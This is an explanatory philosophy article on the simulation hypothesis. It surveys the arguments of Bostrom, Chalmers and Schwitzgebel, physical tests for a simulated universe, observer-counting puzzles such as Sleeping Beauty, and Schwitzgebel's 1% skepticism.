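Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), agrees that the consciousness of others is a serious problem, but he isn't sure that anything could behave just like a person without any mental states. The extreme example is Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary program that looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation. Chalmers answers that nobody could build it because there are too many possible conversations. With only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, a table covering twenty turns would need 10⁶⁰ entries. He thinks that a perfect functional copy of a person would be conscious under our laws of nature. He finds it harder to rule out a nonconscious system that only behaves like a person, such as a sophisticated language model, though he judged that the GPT models existing then fell short of fully humanlike behaviour.

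Schwitzgebel had already tried to imitate a particular person with a language model. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and then the model ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best. They then asked 425 participants to find Dennett's answer among the five, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, well short of the 80% the researchers had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

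That study used short written answers, with no chance to ask follow-up questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat by text with a person and a language model for five minutes, then say which was human. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants judged it to be the human 73% of the time.

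If such language models are not conscious, Bostrom's evidence is weak when contact is brief and written, as it was during Schwitzgebel's half hour in his office. It is stronger for someone who has shared a house with another person for twenty years, provided those years really happened. Chalmers adds that a convincing language model of a person is itself a sort of high-grade simulation, so simulators who used one would still have a lot of work to do. Even so, a sim could be the only conscious being in such a simulation.

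### Physical tests

Simulators who take shortcuts might leave traces. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers gives the example of a bowl of ice that melts while nobody is watching. A simple model that supplies the water's temperature a day later may be enough. If someone watches the ice melt, the simulators need more detail, and if someone records it for later analysis, they need far more. Simplifying a hurricane would be riskier, because a hurricane affects so much around it that careful study might reveal the shortcut. Simulators could avoid this by controlling what their sims observe.

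Physicists often calculate how the strong nuclear force behaves by replacing continuous space and time with a lattice, or grid of separate points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) considered how growing computer power might extend this method, and asked what signs people could observe if their whole universe ran on a cubic lattice. Such a lattice has preferred directions, whereas the known laws of physics treat all directions alike. According to the University of Washington, where Savage and Davoudi worked, the lattice might show up as a limit on the energy of cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. The most energetic ones would also favour certain directions.

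Cosmic rays above a certain energy lose some of it in collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang. SciTechDaily reported that the lattice would be detectable only if its own energy limit were about the same. That requires a spacing of around 10⁻¹² femtometres, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. With a finer lattice, physicists would see nothing unusual. The simulators might also use a completely different kind of lattice. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Could we detect it if we are living in a simulation?* (2020), Davoudi said that telescopes had found no preferred direction so far. According to the quoted article, finding one wouldn't prove that we are sims, because an unsimulated universe could have the same feature.

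The test assumes that the simulators calculate physics from the bottom up, on a lattice like the ones physicists use today. Simulators running a single room for ten minutes would have no reason to include cosmic rays. If a physicist were in the room, the simulators could give her a memory of reading that the rays show no preferred direction.

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimates the energy needed to process the information in a simulation in three cases: the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at a resolution just fine enough to match observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case, the requirement is impossibly large for simulators whose universe has the same physical properties as ours. Vazza allows that simulators in a very different universe might manage it. If we are sims, we can't directly observe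 the physics of the simulators' universe.

Even the least demanding of these cases is a planet, so the estimates don't rule out a simulated city or room. They may even support Schwitzgebel's pessimism, because if our simulators live under physics like ours and lack the resources to simulate a planet, then any simulation we inhabit must be small.

The philosopher Preston Greene argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) that scientists should not run such tests, because simulators might shut down a simulation whose inhabitants learned they were simulated. He thinks the tests could destroy our world if we are sims, and would probably teach us little otherwise.

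## What counting observers can show

If sims and ordinary people could make the same observations, we can't find out which we are by observing more. The best-known argument for taking the simulation hypothesis seriously relies instead on how many of each there may be. Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) begins with the computing power that a technologically mature, or "posthuman", civilization could have. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse.

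He then estimates how many operations it would take to run an "ancestor-simulation", which reproduces the mental life of everyone who has ever lived. He supposes that 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, with brains that perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and puts the total at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Those inputs multiply to about ten times as much, but the difference hardly matters, because a computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second and so finish the simulation in less than a thousandth of a second.

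The share of sims among all observers with experiences like ours is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1),

where f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number that each interested civilization runs. Suppose that one civilization in a thousand survives long enough, that one in a thousand of the survivors is interested, and that each interested one runs a billion simulations. The share of sims is then 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Because N could be so large, Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

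- almost no civilizations at our level become posthuman;
- almost no posthuman civilizations want to run ancestor-simulations;
- almost everyone with experiences like ours is a sim.

Bostrom thought it sensible to divide our credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities in his simulation argument, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we are sims. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he speaks only of a "substantial probability" and prefers not to give a number.

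The formula assumes that a simulation contains as many people as an unsimulated history does. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog pointed out in 2011 that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, each of those runs a thousand simulations on average, and each simulation has a hundredth of the people in a real history, then only half of all observers are sims. So if simulations tend to be small, the case for our being in one at all is weaker.

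### From the share of sims to our own credence

Bostrom says that if we learned that 99% of people with experiences like ours are sims, we should be 99% confident that we are sims, unless we have information that bears on which group we belong to. He compares this to the question of whether you carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it, however much you differ from everyone else in other ways.

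He also gives a continuity argument. If everyone were a sim, we could deduce that we were sims. As the share of sims rises through 98%, 99% and 99.9%, our credence should therefore rise smoothly towards certainty, rather than staying low and jumping only at 100%.

Schwitzgebel resisted this in a 2011 email exchange with Bostrom. He wrote that as long as one person is not a sim, her grounds for believing that she isn't one may differ from everyone else's. If 10,000 deluded people have thought they were Napoleon, it would be odd to tell the real Napoleon that his credence in being Napoleon should be only 1 in 10,000. This reply draws on externalism, the view that facts a believer can't check can help justify her belief.

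Bostrom answered that if simulators moved someone in and out of a simulation on alternate days without her noticing, and she always bet that she was outside, she would lose half the time. People who bet this way when nearly everyone is a sim would soon "deplete their kids' college funds". A reader replied that externalists can advise Napoleon to bet that he is Napoleon and others not to bet that they are, and that few would go broke if everyone followed this advice. Schwitzgebel agreed, and added that a rational person can also go broke by betting against someone who knows more.

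Nobody can tell whether this advice applies to them, because the deluded man will be just as sure that he is the one who should bet. Napoleon also has an army that obeys him, whereas Bostrom's sims and non-sims have no such evidence to tell them apart. Schwitzgebel admitted that the cases differ in important ways, and he doesn't put much weight on externalism in *1% Skepticism*. There he discusses Boltzmann brains, short-lived duplicates of thinking people that form by chance out of disorganized matter. He allows that some philosophical argument might entitle people with real pasts to near certainty, but he isn't certain enough that any such argument works.

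Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, objects to the counting itself. She argues that we are never rationally required to divide our credence in a particular way among the observers we might be. She thinks that in practical matters such credences only express our goals. On this view, Bostrom's bet shows how to act if we want as many people as possible to win, but gives us no reason to believe that we are sims. Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, does not count observers. He holds that simulation scenarios are less probable than others before we consider any evidence, and that our evidence is more likely outside a simulation than inside one. Bostrom would need to dispute at least one of these claims, because his rule applies only when nothing else distinguishes the groups.

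### Sleeping Beauty and the number of sims

Peter Lewis and Don Fallis argued in 2023 that Bostrom's and Chalmers's premises should make them almost certain that they are sims, if they accept the usual view about uncertainty over who or when one is. The argument relies on a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, in which researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between the two awakenings. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half because the coin is fair, but the standard view is that of "thirders", who say one third because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

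Suppose we start with a two-thirds credence that there are no sims and a one-third credence that there are 1,000 sims for every non-sim, with the same number of non-sims in both cases. Bostrom's approach keeps the one-third credence fixed, so our credence in being sims is 1/3 × 1,000/1,001, or about 33%. A thirder also weights each possibility by how many observers like us it contains. The odds of there being no sims rather than many become 2 to 1,001, and the credence in being a sim rises to 1,000/1,003, or about 99.7%.

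In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) also argues that we are much more likely to be sims than not. Thomas uses the expected number of sims, which can be high even if there are probably none. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million sims per non-sim gives an expected ratio of 1,000 to one. Many readers will take this as a reason to distrust the method, since an unlikely possibility can dominate the result just by containing enough people.

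### Large simulations contain more people

The same kind of counting favours large simulations over small ones. Schwitzgebel imagines a society that creates a million simulations of one person alone in a room and a single simulation of a planet with a billion people. The small simulations are a million times more common, but they contain only a million of the 1,001,000,000 sims. If you are equally likely to be any of these people, you are a thousand times more likely to be on the planet than alone in a room.

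| One-person simulations for each simulation of a billion people | Share of sims who live alone |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9% |
| 1 billion | 50% |
| 10 billion | 91% |

A billion one-person simulations contain as many observers as one large simulation with a billion people in it. If each small simulation is a room of 50 people, 20 million rooms are enough. Bostrom's figure for a large simulation is about 100 billion people, because an ancestor-simulation includes everyone who has ever lived.

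Schwitzgebel accepts that the greater number of observers in large simulations is a reason not to divide our credence evenly among simulations, but he thinks the resources needed to run large simulations may outweigh it. The simulations people run today are mostly small games and scientific projects. Planet-sized ones, such as climate models, represent people only as aggregates. Chalmers replies that the count already reflects the resources needed, since they are the reason for supposing that small simulations are far more common. He argues that as long as there are fewer than a billion or so small simulations for each large one, most of our credence should go to the large ones.

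Chalmers's reply seems right as far as it goes, and Bostrom's estimates strengthen it. Bostrom thinks that simulating brains takes most of the computation in a simulation. If so, a billion one-person simulations take about as much computation as one simulation of a billion people that lasts equally long. Small simulations would then contain most of the sims only if simulators used more computation on them in total than on large ones, however little each one needed.

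It also matters whether we count people or moments of experience. A billion people who each live for 50 years have about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ ten-minute stretches of life among them, so it would take that many ten-minute simulations of one person to match their total experience.

But this counting assumes that someone builds large simulations. Schwitzgebel's observation about present-day simulations is more troubling if we read it as a reason to doubt that anyone would. Suppose we have a 10% credence that simulators build only small simulations, and that sims would greatly outnumber non-sims either way. On Bostrom's approach, about 10% of our credence in being sims should go to small simulations, no matter how many people a simulated planet would have held. A thirder using the numbers in Schwitzgebel's example would reduce this to about 0.1%. The disagreement about Sleeping Beauty therefore affects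 how large we should think our simulation is, as well as whether we should think we are in one.

This would be one way to arrive at the one in ten or more that Chalmers allows for small simulations.

### Why anyone would run a simulation

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doesn't take the simulation hypothesis seriously, partly because he doubts that simulators would have a motive. Chalmers answers that they would have the motives people have now, including science, engineering and prediction. He adds that someone who could easily simulate whole universes might try out different laws of nature, but he finds it harder to see why anyone would want to simulate a person with few memories for a few minutes.

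Godfrey-Smith also suspects that consciousness depends on specifically biological processes, such as electrical oscillations in living neurons. Chalmers thinks that it depends on the pattern of activity, and that a computer could reproduce that pattern. He adds that even someone who doubts this view should give it some credence. If we give 10% to the claim that conscious humanlike sims are possible and, independently, 10% to the claim that non-sims would make many of them, we get a 1% credence that most humanlike beings are sims. Godfrey-Smith (2025) replied that he aimed to show that some of the main reasons people give for thinking consciousness could run on other materials are bad.

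Civilizations might also avoid running simulations out of fear. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, points out that advanced sims could build simulations of their own, whose inhabitants could do the same. Every layer draws on the computers at the bottom, which have finite power. By running such simulations, a civilization that can't rule out being simulated therefore risks overloading the system that sustains it, or provoking its own simulators into shutting it down. Harris concludes that posthuman civilizations would probably not run complex simulations with conscious inhabitants, so we are probably not sims.

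Even if Harris is right, this fear wouldn't deter anyone from simulating a room for ten minutes, because its occupants would have no time to build anything. The argument makes it less likely that we are sims, but more likely that, if we are, our simulation is small.

Simulators may also prefer some people to others. Bostrom suggests in his FAQ that partial simulations might include world-historical figures in full and represent everyone else with unconscious characters that take little computation. Very famous people would then have an additional reason to suspect that they are sims.

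### One percent doubt

Schwitzgebel has much lower credences than Bostrom or Chalmers. In *1% Skepticism*, he multiplies his credences that the universe contains many sims, that we are among them if so, and that our simulation is small or unstable enough to make us badly wrong. He doesn't give a number for each, but three credences of 10% would produce his result of about 0.1%, give or take a factor of ten.

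Schwitzgebel gives a more detailed calculation for the possibility that he is dreaming. He assigns a 20% credence to being wrong about what dreams are generally like and, if he is, a 20% credence to often dreaming of ordinary scenes like sitting in his office, which together make 4%. He multiplies this by 5%, because most such experiences would still happen while he was awake, and then twice by 50% for general philosophical caution. This gives 0.05%, which he rounds to about 0.1%. The result depends heavily on his guesses, since replacing each 20% with 5% would give 0.003%.

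He adds about 0.1% for cosmological possibilities, such as being a Boltzmann brain or the plaything of a careless god, and a little for scenarios he hasn't thought of. His total for all skeptical scenarios is 0.1% to 1%, again give or take a factor of ten. He leaves out some bare possibilities, such as aliens having put his brain in a vat last night, which he gives less than 0.0001% because no evidence supports it.

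In *Reality+*, Chalmers put the chance that we are in a simulation at 25% or more. Most of that goes to large simulations, which he doesn't consider skeptical scenarios. But if one tenth of it goes to small ones, his credence in being in a small simulation is at least 2.5%, which is more than Schwitzgebel's central estimate for all skeptical scenarios combined. In his 2024 commentary, Schwitzgebel gives only 0.1% to 1% to being in any simulation, so even if 90% of that went to small ones, his credence in being in one would be at most 0.9%. On these assumptions, Chalmers has more reason than Schwitzgebel to worry about small simulations, even though he thinks a simulation would probably be large.

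### Evidence that undermines itself

The simulation argument draws on what we know about computers, but if we are sims, that knowledge comes from inside the simulation. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012), Birch accuses Bostrom of being selectively skeptical. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computing to show that posthumans could run many simulations, but his counting rule requires that we have no evidence about whether our own hands are real or simulated. It would be strange to know more about planet-sized computers than about our hands. Lyle Crawford raised a similar objection in 2013.

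Bostrom answers in his FAQ that we are either sims or not. If we aren't, our evidence about computing is sound and the argument works. If we are, simulations exist, and he thinks almost everyone like us is a sim. Birch had already disputed this last step. For all a sim knows, simulating one person requires a computer the size of a galaxy, and very few sims exist. Birch imagines being told that 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA, when only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. It isn't clear that your credence in being a carrier should then be 60% or more. In a later online discussion, Birch accepted that he had misstated the formal principle at this point, but offered a corrected version and stood by his conclusion.

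Schwitzgebel's defence is more modest, and suits his lower credence. Suppose you know the outside world only through video feeds, and the feeds begin to show evidence that they are unreliable. You should then trust them less, rather than dismiss the evidence as self-defeating and go on trusting them.

Schwitzgebel accepts that such doubt has a limit, because a credence above 50% in one particular skeptical scenario is probably unstable. Someone convinced by physics that she was a Boltzmann brain would have to conclude that she had never learned any physics. Chalmers says that the simulation hypothesis is different, because in a large simulation most of our science is still a good guide to our world. That doesn't help with small simulations, where the laboratories and their results may never have existed. So the case for being in a small simulation can support a modest doubt, but if we were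 completely convinced by it, we would have less reason to accept its premises.

### An afternoon in the garden

Schwitzgebel thinks that even a small doubt can affect what we do. One Sunday he was drinking tea in his garden and couldn't decide whether to weed it or read Borges. He scores reading at 2 for immediate enjoyment and 1 for later benefit, and weeding at −1 for immediate enjoyment and 4 for later benefit, so both come to 3. Then he adds a 1% credence that some skeptical scenario is true and supposes that, if it is, there is a 50% chance that the later benefits never arrive:

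Reading: 2 + (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 0.5 × 1) = 2.995

Weeding: −1 + (0.99 × 4) + (0.01 × 0.5 × 4) = 2.980

He read Borges.

The doubt reduces all later benefits by half a percent, and weeding loses more because more of its value comes later. But the doubt favors reading only because the options were otherwise tied. If weeding had been better by more than 0.015 without the doubt, Schwitzgebel should still have weeded. With a doubt of 0.1%, that threshold would fall to 0.0015. He doesn't recommend spending one's retirement savings in Las Vegas, and he concedes that he may have been looking for an excuse to read.

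The calculation also assumes that a skeptical scenario leaves the immediate enjoyment intact. A Boltzmann brain probably wouldn't finish the first sentence.

### Whether to hope that we are not sims

Schwitzgebel thinks we should hope we aren't sims, even if our simulation is large and stable. Our existence would depend on the whims of simulators, and we have little reason to expect them to be kind. If they exist, they could presumably have given Hitler a heart attack but chose not to. He argues that a child's death is worse if it results from murder or neglect than if it is an unforeseeable accident, and in a simulation every death would be partly the simulators' fault.

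Chalmers replies that this is the old problem of evil, which arises for any creator. He suspects that if we have a creator, it is morally imperfect at best. But he isn't sure that learning this would make things much worse for us, since we already know how much suffering there is. We might worry more that the world will suddenly end, but also have more hope of an afterlife.
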